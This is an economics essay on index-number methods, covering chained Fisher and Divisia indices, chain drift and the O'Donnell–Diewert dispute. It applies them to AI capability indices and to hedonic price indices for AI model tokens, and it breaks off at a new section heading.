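Until the end of 1995, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis calculated real GDP, the country's output with price changes removed, at the prices of a single base year. Steven Landefeld and colleagues made the Bureau's case against this method in 1995, writing that fixed weights overstate growth after the base year and understate it before (quoted in O'Donnell 2026, *Proper Quantity Indexes for Coherent Productivity Comparisons*). This is another example of the Gerschenkron effect, involving computers rather than tractors. In January 1996 the Bureau switched to a chained Fisher index, which calculates each year's growth using the prices of that year and the year before.

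Karl Whelan, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, later used the old method to calculate GDP growth for 1998. The result was 4.5 per cent at 1995 prices, 6.5 per cent at 1990 prices, 18.8 per cent at 1980 prices and 37.4 per cent at 1970 prices. The computing power that people bought in 1998 would have been extremely expensive in 1970, so at 1970 prices the growth in computers far outweighs the growth in everything else.

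Diewert's figures for US consumer spending, which he divides into 15 categories, show the same problem on a smaller scale.

| Prices used | Growth, 2000 to 2025 | Growth in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of 2000 | 100.4% | −0.5% |
| Prices of 2025 | 75.2% | −3.7% |
| Chained Fisher index | 81.3% | −3.3% |

At the prices of 2000, the pandemic year barely registers. Restaurants, travel and health care shrank, but Americans bought 21 per cent more recreational goods, a category whose price had fallen by two thirds since 2000. That increase added about 2.4 percentage points to growth at 2000 prices and 0.5 points at 2025 prices. (Diewert's price table gives housing exactly the same prices as miscellaneous nondurable goods in every year, which is probably a copying error, so the last two rows are illustrations rather than reliable growth rates.)

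### Chain drift

Frequently renewing the weights has a drawback. Suppose a shop sells two goods. Good A costs $1, drops to $0.50 in a sale, and then returns to $1. Good B always costs $1.

| Period | Price of A | Amount of A bought | Amount of B bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 1.00 | 10 | 10 |
| During the sale | 0.50 | 50 | 10 |
| After the sale | 1.00 | 10 | 10 |

The first basket costs 20 dollars before the sale and 15 during it, so the first link of a chained Laspeyres price index is 0.75. The sale basket costs 35 dollars during the sale and would cost 60 afterwards, so the second link is 60 / 35 = 1.714. The product of the two links is 1.286, so the index shows inflation of 28.6 per cent even though every price is back where it began. This error, called chain drift, arises because buyers had five times as much of A in their baskets when its price rose as when it fell,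 which gives the rise a larger weight. If the shop held the same sale every month, the index would be about 20 times its starting level after a year.

The Fisher index is correct in this case. Its two links, 0.661 and 1.512, multiply to 1 because the Fisher index passes the time reversal test and the second step exactly undoes the first. But real shoppers stock up during a sale, so suppose they buy only 2 units of A just after it and return to 10 units one period later. The second link is now 1.368, the third is 1 because no price changes, and the chained Fisher index ends at 0.905. Prices and purchases are the same as before the sale, but the index has fallen by 9.5 per cent. Diewert calls such price movements bouncing. Annual averages smooth out most sales, so chain drift is a much bigger worry for a weekly index of supermarket prices than for yearly GDP.

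### The Divisia index and the circularity test

One might blame the drift on steps that are too long. In the 1920s the French economist François Divisia proposed an index with infinitely short ones. At each moment, the growth rate of his quantity index is the average of the goods' growth rates, weighted by their spending shares at that moment:

d ln Q / dt = Σ sᵢ × d ln qᵢ / dt

Here Q is the index, qᵢ is the quantity of good i, and sᵢ is its share. Adding up these growth rates over a period gives the logarithm of the index. A chained Törnqvist index with short steps approximates Q.

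But a chained index can depend on the order in which outputs grow. Take two countries in which computers account for 80 per cent of spending in the first half of a decade and 20 per cent in the second half, with bread making up the rest. Both countries double their output of both goods over the decade, so the index should grow by a factor of 2 in each. In the first country, computer output doubles in the first half and bread output in the second, so the index grows by a factor of 2^0.8 × 2^0.8 = 3.03. In the second country, bread output doubles in the first half and computer output in the second, so the index grows by a factor of only 2^0.2 × 2^0.2 = 1.32.

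In 1973 Charles Hulten examined the conditions under which the path does not affect the index. They hold if buyers have fixed homothetic preferences and always choose optimally, because the shares then follow from the quantities and the index tracks a single function of those quantities. In the example, by contrast, the shares change for an outside reason, such as fashion.

The circularity test checks for path dependence. It requires that an index from the first period to the third equal the index from the first to the second times the index from the second to the third, whatever happened in the second. An index with constant weights passes. Fisher and Törnqvist indices generally fail, although Diewert notes that the Törnqvist index passes exactly when spending shares follow straight-line trends. Irving Fisher knew that his index failed and accepted this because he thought each pair of years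 needed its own weights. In Diewert's data, a direct Fisher comparison of 2000 and 2025 gives growth of 87.4 per cent (about 2.5 per cent a year), and the chained one gives 81.3 per cent (about 2.4 per cent a year).

### O'Donnell against Diewert

O'Donnell, an economist at the University of Queensland, argues that an index must be transitive to measure quantities at all. "Transitive" is his term for the property behind the circularity test. In his theory, a single function Q assigns a total to every bundle of goods, and a quantity index is the ratio of two such totals. He calls such indices "proper".

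He supports this with an example of four firms, each making two products from one input. Firm D uses three times as much input as firm A and makes three times as much of each product, so the two are equally productive. When O'Donnell chains Fisher indices from A through B and C to D, D's output comes out as 5.2 times A's instead of 3 times, and D seems 74 per cent more productive than A. Firms B and C make identical products from the same input but face different prices. Even without chaining, the Fisher index makes B 2.92 times as productive as A and C only 2.00 times.

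O'Donnell also rejects the substitution bias argument that persuaded the Bureau to change its method, because he thinks it confuses quantities with values. If two bundles are identical, a quantity index should be the same for both, whatever has happened to prices.

Diewert's March 2026 paper responds to O'Donnell's work from 2012 to 2018. Its sharpest objection is to O'Donnell's claim that the choice of Q is "generally a matter of taste". Diewert imagines a prime minister who dislikes the latest inflation figure and asks the chief statistician to use different weights. The statistician could not justify refusing by appealing to taste.

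Diewert's other objections are more technical and concern two of O'Donnell's practical indices. The first values all quantities at the average prices of the whole period, which treats the goods as perfect substitutes. The second is a weighted geometric mean with constant shares, which assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 and falls to zero if any quantity does. Both use averages over all years, so each new year of data changes the weights and therefore the growth rates for past years. Diewert calls this the extension problem and concedes that nobody has fully solved it. He also credits O'Donnell for starting from quantities rather than prices, because a product that is not yet on sale has a known quantity, zero, but no known price.

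In June O'Donnell restated his position and answered several common objections. He points out that proper indices do not always need constant weights. One type gives each firm the weights that maximise its score, provided that no firm scores above 1 with those weights. This type does not solve the extension problem, because a new firm that outperforms the rest can change their scores. He also argues that the flexibility of the Fisher index, which economists count in its favour, holds only near a single point and gives little information about long comparisons.

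The dispute hardly matters for US consumption, where O'Donnell's two practical indices show growth of 82.0 and 80.9 per cent over the 25 years and the chained Fisher index shows 81.3. It matters when prices and quantities fluctuate sharply, as they do among the four firms. Diewert's preferred method is meant to handle both situations by linking each period to the one that most resembles it in prices or quantities, instead of always to the previous one. In the stockpiling example, it would link the last period directly to the first and find no change. For US consumption, it reproduces the chain of neighbouring years. Diewert used to say that this method guaranteed freedom from drift, but he now calls that claim too strong, because goods with smooth trends can dominate the choice of links while other goods fluctuate.

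An AI capability index is more like O'Donnell's comparison of firms than an index of US consumption. It has to rank dozens of models, including some that came out in the same month with very different strengths, and a ranking is useless if it depends on which other models link the two being compared. Any index that gives each model one number automatically avoids this problem, since the gap between the first and third models is the sum of the gaps in between, but the problem returns when the tests change.

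### Splicing versions

GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on one version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and 53 on a later one because Artificial Analysis had changed the index. Anyone who compared Astra's 53 with an earlier model's 55 on the old version would wrongly conclude that AI had become less capable.

The usual repair is splicing, in which someone uses models with scores on both versions to convert old scores to the new scale. Statistical offices do this when they change baskets, and they can multiply the whole old series by a single ratio because a price index has a true zero. Composite scores lack one, so there are several plausible conversions. Suppose that a second model scored 50 on the old version and 45 on the new one, and that the best model of a year earlier scored 30 on the old version and nobody has tested it since. (Apart from Astra's, these scores are invented.)

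| Conversion | Earlier model on the new scale | Gain up to Astra's 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by Astra's ratio, 53 / 61 | 26.1 | 26.9 points |
| Subtract Astra's difference, 8 | 22.0 | 31.0 points |
| Draw a straight line through both models | 30.5 | 22.5 points |

Estimates of one year's progress range from 22.5 to 31 points. The straight line suits an interval scale best because it allows both the zero and the unit to change, but here it is fitted to two models only 11 points apart and extrapolated 20 points below them. More shared models, especially weak ones, would make the line more reliable.

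A spliced series has the advantage that its published values never change. Most consumer price indices also work this way, to avoid recalculating pensions that the government has already paid. However, each splice adds a permanent error to the series. If those errors tend to go in the same direction, for example because each new version is harder for older models in ways that the link doesn't correct for, they accumulate like chain drift.

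### Refitting all the scores

Epoch AI avoids splices in the ECI by estimating all models and benchmarks together. When it adds a benchmark, it fits the new scores together with the old ones and re-estimates every capability, difficulty and slope. Old benchmarks can stay in the data after they saturate because they still separate the weaker models. There is no boundary between versions where an error could enter, and within a single fit, the gap from model A to model C always equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C.

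The drawback is that adding data can change existing estimates. When Ho and colleagues added earlier models to their fit, the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shrank from 1.05 to 0.99 raw units, or by 6 per cent, although neither model had changed.

Fixing two models at 130 and 150 points makes the ECI look steadier than it is, because any change in their raw scores shifts the scores of all the others. Suppose that new data moved GPT-5 from 2.65 to 2.75 on the raw scale and left Claude 3.5 Sonnet unchanged. GPT-5 would still score 150, but a raw unit would be worth 21.3 points instead of 23.8, and a model at 3.20 would drop from 163.1 to 159.6 without any new results of its own.

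Capability estimates for the newest models will probably be revised the most. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve near zero. With a slope of 1, the difference between scores of 4 and 6 per cent corresponds to 0.43 units of capability, compared with 0.08 for the difference between 49 and 51 per cent. A couple of lucky answers on a very hard test can therefore change an estimate substantially. Once stronger models score near the middle of the range, the benchmark's difficulty can be estimated properly. If it turns out to be easier than it first seemed, the estimates for models that had scored well on it fall.

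Replacing a benchmark can also change the implicit weights. If an index-maker added a corrected edition of a test and kept the original, that test would have roughly twice the influence on the fit. Ho and colleagues make the same point about a benchmark split into two similar halves.

Revision seems acceptable for research, since no pensions depend on the ECI and correcting past scores is better than leaving a permanent error. But a growth rate is meaningful only if both scores come from the same edition, so Epoch AI's old editions are worth keeping, much as economists keep the first published estimates of GDP.

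### An index that renews itself

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried a third approach, the closest of the three to economists' chain indices. They compare their Aggregate State of the Art index (ASOTA) to stock market indices such as the Dow Jones, which continue as their member companies change. Their data come from Papers With Code, a database of published results. When they retrieved it in November 2024, it held 8,858 usable task–dataset pairs, such as English–German translation on a particular set of sentences. Only 1,106 of those pairs, about one in eight, had results from ten or more models.

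When a model beats the best earlier result on a pair, the index counts the relative improvement, so a rise in accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent counts as 5 per cent. For measures of error, it counts the relative fall. It averages each day's improvements, giving more weight to pairs with more published results, then multiplies this average by the number of pairs that improved that day and divides by the number of pairs added over the past year. Chaining these daily growth factors gives the index, which Douglas and Verstyuk report as a logarithm set to 1 in 2009.

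Suppose on one day accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent on a pair with 30 results and from 50 to 60 per cent on a pair with 10. The average improvement, weighted by number of results, is (30 × 5 + 10 × 20) / 40 = 8.75 per cent. If researchers added 500 pairs in the past year, the index rises that day by 8.75 × 2 / 500 = 0.035 per cent.

Douglas and Verstyuk also built a version that divides by all the pairs ever added. With 5,000 pairs, the same day's growth would be 0.0035 per cent, a tenth as much. They prefer the renewing version because it keeps obsolete tests from permanently lowering measured growth. That aim is sensible, but the renewing version's growth rate depends heavily on how many tests people publish. If researchers released twice as many new datasets in a year and models set the same records, measured progress would halve.

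By this measure, AI performance doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, or grew by 26 to 32 per cent a year. Papers and patents on AI doubled about every ten years over a much longer period, and computing resources about every two. The 26 to 32 per cent is not comparable with GDP growth, because the index depends on where each measure's zero point is set. A model that raises accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent counts as a 5.6 per cent improvement if the database lists accuracy, but as a 50 per cent improvement if it lists errors, which fall from 10 to 5 per cent.

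Error measures also introduce their own drift. A single drop in error from 10 to 5 per cent gives a growth factor of 1.5, before the adjustment for the number of pairs. If another team publishes a result of 7.5 per cent in between, the two steps give 1.25 × 1.33 = 1.67. The index rises more when the same progress is spread over more papers, so it fails the circularity test even with a single benchmark. Bouncing cannot occur, because the index counts only records and records never get worse, but this also means that a record achieved partly by luck stays in the index.

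ASOTA is now mainly of historical interest. Its data end just as reasoning models were appearing, and its comparison with the inputs to AI research rests on only 14 yearly observations. Still, it shows that one can build a long series from thousands of short-lived tests without assuming a single underlying ability. The index registers entirely new abilities poorly, because a pair's first result has no earlier score to divide by. A later section discusses this problem.

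### What overlap can and cannot guarantee

All three approaches depend on overlap. ASOTA needs successive results on the same test, while a splice or a joint fit needs models that were run on both the old and new tests. Without such models, the data cannot show how much harder the new tests are. More shared models reduce the random error in the link.

The shared models also have to score well away from 0 and 100 per cent on both tests. Suppose that only one model links an old benchmark to its successor, and it scores 99 per cent on the first and 1 per cent on the second. With slopes of 1, the ECI's curve puts the new benchmark 9.2 units above the old one. If the scores were 98 and 2 per cent, the distance would be 7.8 units. A change of one percentage point on each test therefore moves the estimate by 1.4 units, more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If the scores were 60 and 40 per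 cent, the same change would move it by less than 0.1 units. If designers wait until a benchmark has saturated before building the next one, and then make the next one nearly impossible, the link between the two will be imprecise even if every model takes both tests.

Better-placed scores would not help if the two benchmarks measure different things. Ho and colleagues mention an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that two factors explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is roughly general capability. He named the second "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding but weak vision and mathematics that is common among Claude models.

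Suppose a new coding benchmark replaces an old vision benchmark. A Claude model scores 40 per cent on the vision test and 70 per cent on the coding test, so the coding test seems 1.25 units easier. A Gemini model scores 70 per cent on vision and 40 per cent on coding, so the coding test seems 1.25 units harder. A joint fit with equal numbers of both kinds of model would give the tests equal difficulty, and a fit with more Claude models would give the coding test a lower difficulty. This is the circularity test in another form, because the measured distance between the benchmarks depends on which model links them. Adding more models of both kinds would make the average more precise, but the Claude and Gemini estimates would still differ.

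An index-maker can at least look for this problem by estimating the link separately with each company's models. Close agreement between the estimates would be good evidence that one scale is enough for those benchmarks. But the check is only informative if the scores come from similar conditions, and often they do not. Ho and colleagues took some results from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and others from outside sources, which generally run different models with different software, even on the same benchmark. Part of an apparent difference between two companies' models may therefore come from how they were tested.

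## Quality adjustment and hedonic price indices for AI services

Chaining works well when most of the goods sold in one year are still on sale the next, but badly when better products keep replacing old ones at about the same price, as happens with computers and AI models. The statistician then has to decide how much of the new product's price is due to its higher quality.

### Matched models and hedonic regressions

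A matched-model index compares the prices of only those products on sale in both periods. Suppose a company charges 2 dollars per million tokens for an AI model (a token is a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes). It keeps that price for a year and then replaces the model with a much better one at the same price. Buyers now get far more for their money, but the index shows no change in any month, because the old model's price never moved and the new model has no earlier price.

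The index would have reflected at least part of the improvement if the company had cut the old model's price when the new one appeared. Matched-model indices therefore work well in markets where sellers reprice old products to compete with new ones, and poorly where they don't.

A hedonic index instead uses a regression of price on product characteristics to hold quality constant. Suppose another company replaces all three of its models between January and July:

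| | Capability in January | Capability in July | Price in both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0 | 1 | $1 |
| Medium model | 1 | 2 | $2 |
| Large model | 2 | 3 | $4 |

The regression is

log price = α + β × quality + month effect

α is the level from which log prices start. β is the price gradient, the amount by which the log price rises with each unit of quality. The month effect is the difference in log price between months for models of equal quality. In the table each unit of capability doubles the price, so β is ln 2, or 0.693. The month effect for July comes out at −0.693, and e^−0.693 is 0.5, so the price of a given capability has halved. The table confirms this, since a capability of 1 cost 2 dollars in January and costs 1 dollar in July.

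One can split the month effect into a price term and a quality term:

month effect = change in average log price − β × change in average quality

Here the price term is zero because the company still charges 1, 2 and 4 dollars. Average capability rose by 1 unit, so the quality term is −0.693 and accounts for the whole fall.

The zero and unit of the quality scale do not affect a hedonic index, because α and β absorb any change in them. An interval scale of quality is therefore sufficient, provided the intervals are correct.

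### Computers and microprocessors

Until the mid-1980s, the US national accounts had no price index for computers, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis assumed that computer prices never changed. In December 1985 it adopted a hedonic index, developed with IBM, that measured the quality of a processor by its speed and memory. The steep price falls in the new index are a major reason fixed-weight GDP later became so sensitive to its base year.

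Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, compared the two kinds of index for microprocessors. The official producer price index, which uses matched models, showed that microprocessor prices had almost stopped falling by 2010, although the chips were still getting better. The reason was that Intel had largely stopped cutting the list prices of its existing chips. It cut the price of every desktop chip introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch, but did so for only about a fifth of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. Outsiders could not tell whether Intel had decided to earn more from its older chips or was giving large customers discounts that the lists did not show.

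Byrne and colleagues therefore ran hedonic regressions on list prices from 2000 to 2013. They measured quality with scores from SPEC, an organisation that times chips on standard tasks such as word processing and speech recognition. Their preferred version used only each chip's first four quarterly prices, because later list prices might be fictitious or paid by hardly anyone. Economists had recommended something similar for IBM mainframes in the 1980s. The table gives average yearly price changes.

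| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official matched-model index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical features, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

All the methods gave similar results while Intel was still repricing old chips, but they diverged widely afterwards. A level of performance that cost $100 in 2009 would have cost $78 in 2013 by the official index and $11 by the preferred hedonic index. Nearly half of the hedonic index's four-year decline, measured in logs, comes from the regression for 2010 to 2011 alone.

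The last row shows how much the result depends on the measure of quality. It comes from a regression on clock speed, number of cores, memory and other technical features. Clock speed was a good guide to performance until about 2004, when heat problems stopped it from rising. Intel kept improving its chips in other ways, and by one of SPEC's measures their performance still rose by 29 per cent a year, but the regression picked up little of this. An AI price index that measured quality by a model's parameter count could miss improvements in the same way. Benchmark scores are closer to what a buyer wants, which is why Byrne and colleagues prefer measures of performance.

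### Zhu's price index for AI

AI companies also tend to keep the prices of old models unchanged and release better models at similar prices. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applied both methods to text and code models sold to developers by the token. The data contain 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, with most of the prices recovered from archived web pages. Each price is a weighted average of the model's input and output token prices, with input weighted three to one.

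Zhu measures quality on a capability scale fitted to 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Like the ECI, the scale uses a logistic curve to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. Ten "anchor" benchmarks, which have scores for both older and newer models, connect the generations. Zhu fits these first, holds their difficulties and slopes fixed, and then places everything else on the scale they define. GPQA Diamond, a science test, sets the scale's zero and unit. The main comparisons use 496 models that have both a price and a capability estimate.

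Zhu runs the regression over 13 months at a time, keeps only the last month's price change, and chains these changes together. This lets β vary over time, because the market may pay less for an extra unit of capability in one year than in another.

From January 2025 to July 2026 the hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year in logs (95 per cent interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40 per cent a year (10 to 59 per cent). The matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or 7 per cent. By these estimates, the matched-model index missed 86 per cent of the log decline (interval 37 to 97 per cent).

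As in the three-model example, the whole decline comes from the quality term. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, while the quality term was −0.58. Average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, or about 0.97 a year. Multiplying that annual rise by the median β of 0.56 gives 0.55, close to the 0.58 that Zhu gets by valuing each month's gain at the β of its own window.

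The index fell in steps, with half of the total change occurring in February and September 2025. In both months, the movement came almost entirely from newly listed models rather than those already on sale. Removing OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, two small and cheap models, one at a time suggests that they account for 43 and 21 per cent of the September fall, respectively. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall overall, with changes adding up to +0.05 (interval −0.19 to +0.28). Starting the series one month later lowers the yearly rate from 0.51 to 0.43, and a rate from such a short and uneven period is a poor basis for a forecast.

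Zhu's first version of the paper reported a faster decline, 0.73 a year up to August 2026. But August was the only month with prices from live web pages rather than archived copies, and almost all the listings in the data changed between July and August. For the 203 models with prices in both months, the median price change was zero. The apparent fall came from the change of source, so the November version ends the series in July. This decision seems right, although Zhu made it after seeing the August result and overruled a rule fixed in advance, as the paper discloses.

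The index also weights every model on sale equally, whether thousands of companies use it or none. Zhu could check the effect of usage only for 56 models in 2025, with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. For these models, a simpler hedonic index fell by 1.94 a year in logs when unweighted and by 3.07 when weighted by token share. The matched-model index for the same models rose in both cases. Usage weights therefore make the hedonic decline steeper in this group, but the group is unusual, since even its unweighted hedonic index falls almost four times as fast as the main one. Token shares also give cheap models more weight than the spending shares used in a Törnqvist index would.

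### The audit of the capability scale

The result depends on capability estimates that are uncertain, much more so for some models than for others. Zhu handles this in three ways.

The simplest method uses the point estimates as if they were exact. The second, regression calibration, moves uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered the market in the same month. If a model's estimate is 1 unit above that average, calibration keeps about 0.94 of the unit when the standard error is 0.135 (the median), but only 0.22 when it is 1. The third method draws 20 "plausible values" for each model from the range that its benchmark scores allow, and averages the results. Zhu chose this method in advance. Because the draws don't use price data, they weaken the measured link between price and capability, which makes β too small and the estimated decline too slow.

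None of these is clearly correct, and the estimate ranges from 0.51 to 0.89 depending on the choice. The choice of benchmarks matters as much. Zhu looked for signs that some anchors were unreliable, mainly because of contamination, meaning that companies might have trained models on the test questions. A contaminated benchmark should behave differently for models that could have seen it, so the first test compared models released before and after each benchmark came out. But seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly every model in the data, which left few or no earlier models to compare. The second test checked whether models of equal capability score differently depending on their release year, after allowing for ceiling effects. Zhu could apply it to nine anchors, and it flagged six: MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag and GSM8K, all tests of knowledge, reasoning or school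 mathematics.

Zhu then refitted the scale without those six. The old and new capability estimates have a rank correlation of 0.998, so the ranking of models barely changes. The estimated price decline changes much more. The table gives the decline in logs per year, with 95 per cent intervals.

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten anchors | Without the flagged six |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
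| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Point estimates | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Dropping the benchmarks reduces the decline by 0.40 and 0.51 under the last two treatments, more than half in each case, and the intervals for both reductions exclude zero. With plausible values, the reduction is 0.17, and its interval includes zero.

The three-model example shows how this can happen. Suppose a different set of benchmarks scores the capabilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 0, 0.5, 2.5 and 3. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, and average capability still rises by 1 unit between January and July. But the log prices no longer lie on straight lines, and the best-fitting β drops from 0.693 to 0.495. The estimated price fall is then 39 per cent instead of 50, although the models' prices and ranking are unchanged.

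Much the same happens in Zhu's data. With point estimates, average capability on sale rises by 1.48 standard deviations with all ten anchors and by 1.55 without the six flagged ones, but the median β drops from 1.00 to 0.48 when those six are removed. The two scales differ most in the earliest period. In the first 13-month window, β is 1.24 with all the anchors and 0.27 without the six, while in the last it is 0.63 and 0.49. This is probably because the flagged tests supply much of the information about older models, so dropping them changes the distances between those models most.

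Removing the six anchors does not necessarily improve the estimate. According to a table in Zhu's appendix, the first test could be applied to three anchors, WeirdML, OTIS Mock AIME and METR's time horizons, and it flagged all three. These are among the four anchors that remain after the exclusion. The fourth, MATH Level 5, narrowly passed the only test that could be applied to it. Nine of the ten anchors were therefore flagged by at least one test, and the exclusion may just replace one doubtful scale with another.

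It is also unclear whether contamination is the cause. Models from different years differ in other ways, such as how much their developers trained them to reason step by step. If there is more than one kind of ability, as the contrast between Claude and Gemini models suggests, a benchmark could favour newer models even if none of its questions had leaked. Zhu gives a similar caveat and treats the exercise as a measure of how much the index depends on these tests, not as proof that the tests are bad.

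The flagged anchors concern the first of the audit's four questions, whether scores measure what they are meant to. Zhu concludes that they do not. The other questions are whether performance extends beyond these benchmarks, whether the scale agrees with outside evidence, and whether an index built on it would be suitable for official use.

On the second check, the data are too sparse to show whether capability is one ability or several. The scale passes the third check, with a rank correlation of 0.930 with the ECI and about 0.70 with people's preferences on LMArena, a site where users compare answers. But Zhu points out that almost any competent measure would pass, and the audit has just shown how little such correlations guarantee. A stricter comparison with question-level results from five benchmarks gave a median correlation of 0.728, and only 0.098 for chess puzzles. On the fourth check,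 Zhu found that capability estimates are most precise for the best models, because developers and testers run them on more benchmarks. Zhu had expected these estimates to be the least precise because of saturation.

In every version, the central estimate of the hedonic decline is larger than the matched-model one, by a factor of at least 4.7. The size of the difference is much less certain, and without the flagged six the interval for the gap between the two indices always includes zero. Growth rates from composite capability indices warrant the same caution.

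### The price of a finished task

The price per token can fall while what a user pays for a job rises, because reasoning models often use many more tokens than their predecessors. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many on a job, the job costs 50 per cent more.

Zhu therefore multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it uses on a fixed set of tasks. The results are too imprecise to show a decline in quality-adjusted prices. In logs, one version of the index rises by 0.31 a year, another rises by 0.79, and the version chosen in advance falls by 0.48, with an interval from −1.45 to 0.62. All the other intervals also include zero, and Zhu withdrew the per-task result of the first version.

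The token counts are the main problem, because Artificial Analysis measured them only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to assume that each model had used the same number in all earlier months. These data are compatible with either a large fall or a rise in the price of finished work.

### Tracking the cheapest model at a fixed score

Other researchers have found much faster declines. They usually pick a benchmark score and follow the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks and found that the price per token fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines were the most recent, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

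Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used the prices of running whole benchmarks to find that a given level of performance gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. They attribute a factor of about 3 to better algorithms, after limiting the comparison to open models, where competition keeps margins low, and dividing out the falling price of hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a closely related estimate of 3.22 times a year for scores on GPQA Diamond (90 per cent interval 1.54 to 6.75). Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI extended the method to the cost of completing tasks. Allowing for every combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget, they find that the lowest cost of reaching a given performance has fallen about 13-fold each year since 2023. Epoch AI announced in September 2026 that AI was getting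 cheaper faster than any other transformative technology.

The table converts all these rates to the same form.

| Method | What it holds constant | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|
| Matched models | The model itself | 1.07 |
| Zhu's hedonic index | Estimated capability, across all models on sale | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.4 across the six versions) |
| Cost of running a benchmark | The score | 5 to 10 |
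| Cheapest price per token | The score | 9 to 900 |
| Cheapest way to complete tasks | The level of performance | About 13 |

Part of the gap comes from following the cheapest model instead of all of them. Suppose ten models of equal capability cost 10 dollars each, and an eleventh arrives at 1 dollar. The lowest price falls by 90 per cent, but the geometric average of all the prices falls by only 19 per cent. A customer who switches at once saves 90 per cent, while one who stays with an old model, perhaps because switching means testing everything again, saves nothing. The lack of proper spending weights in Zhu's index matters so much because they would show how many customers switch.

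That cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest models in the same data. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by 37 per cent a year, a factor of only 1.6. Among those in the top quarter, it fell by 57 per cent a year, a factor of 2.3. The studies cover different years and use different scores, and the choice of score can make a very large difference, as the range from 9 to 900 shows. A series also has further to fall if it starts when only the best model can reach the chosen score, because that model sells at a premium. The OECD's quality-adjusted index for AI models of several kinds, which does not rely on a single score, fell by about 80 per cent between March 2023 and January 2025. This is a factor of 2.4 a year, at the top of Zhu's range, though for an earlier period.

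Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. Under the same price lists, a company that insists on the newest model may pay several times more this year, while one that needs only last year's ability can expect a much smaller bill.

### Capability and output

Dividing revenue by a price index gives a measure of quantity. If revenue from AI services doubles in a year while prices fall by 7 per cent, as in the matched-model index, the quantity of services grows by a factor of 2 / 0.93, or about 2.15. With Zhu's main hedonic index it grows by a factor of 3.3, and the six versions of that index give factors from 2.8 to 4.9. The choice of index could matter for official statistics, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models without hedonic adjustment for software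 in the consumer price index.

The 3.3 figure measures services sold, adjusted for their quality, rather than the capability of the best model. If a company signed up twice as many customers for the same model at the same price, its revenue and the quantity of services would double, but capability would not change. If a laboratory built a far more capable model and kept it for internal use, the best model's capability would jump, but sales would stay the same.

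Economists already distinguish the quality of a machine, such as a tractor's power, from output, such as the land that farmers plough with all their tractors. The ECI resembles the tractor's power. Like the capability estimates in Zhu's regression, it measures the model and does not depend on how many people use the model or what they use it for. Comparing a yearly rise in the ECI with GDP growth is therefore a bit like comparing growth in engine power with growth in the harvest.

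The quality term of a hedonic index measures capability only indirectly, through its effect on prices, as Byrne and colleagues stress about their own. In their regressions for 2008 to 2012, a chip with a 10 per cent higher SPEC speed score cost about 28 per cent more. For AI, the relation between capability and price is also unstable, and whether the market's premium for better models shrank or grew depends on the benchmarks used. With all ten anchors and point estimates, one standard deviation of capability multiplied the price by about 3.5 in Zhu's first window and by 1.9 in the last. Without the six flagged anchors, the factor rose from 1.3 to 1.6.

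The difference between capability and output also appears when models are given actual work. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own real work tasks. None met its standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of the ECI. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. This capacity is much closer to a quantity, since it concerns how much work the chips could process, but it does not account for how well the agents do that work.

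A quality-adjusted price index also does not fully measure how much better off AI makes people. The economist Ariel Pakes showed in 2003 that a hedonic index gives only an upper limit on the true change in the cost of living, for reasons similar to those for the Laspeyres price index. In the three-model example, someone who bought a capability of 1 for 2 dollars in January can buy the same capability for 1 dollar in July. One dollar therefore keeps that buyer as well off as before, and less might be enough if a different combination of purchases suits them better at the new prices. The buyer's cost of living has fallen by at least half, but the index does not show whether it has fallen further. This argument applies to an index that reprices the old models at the new month's prices for quality. A pooled regression like Zhu's may not give exactly the same number.

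Pakes also warned against reading β as what buyers would pay for extra quality. It reflects sellers' costs and profit margins too, and AI companies may sell below cost to win customers. If one company ended its subsidies and doubled all its prices, the quality-adjusted price would rise even though its models were as useful as before. The upper limit also requires an earlier purchase that can be repriced, so it excludes the value of work that no model could do before at any price.

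## New goods and abilities that start from zero

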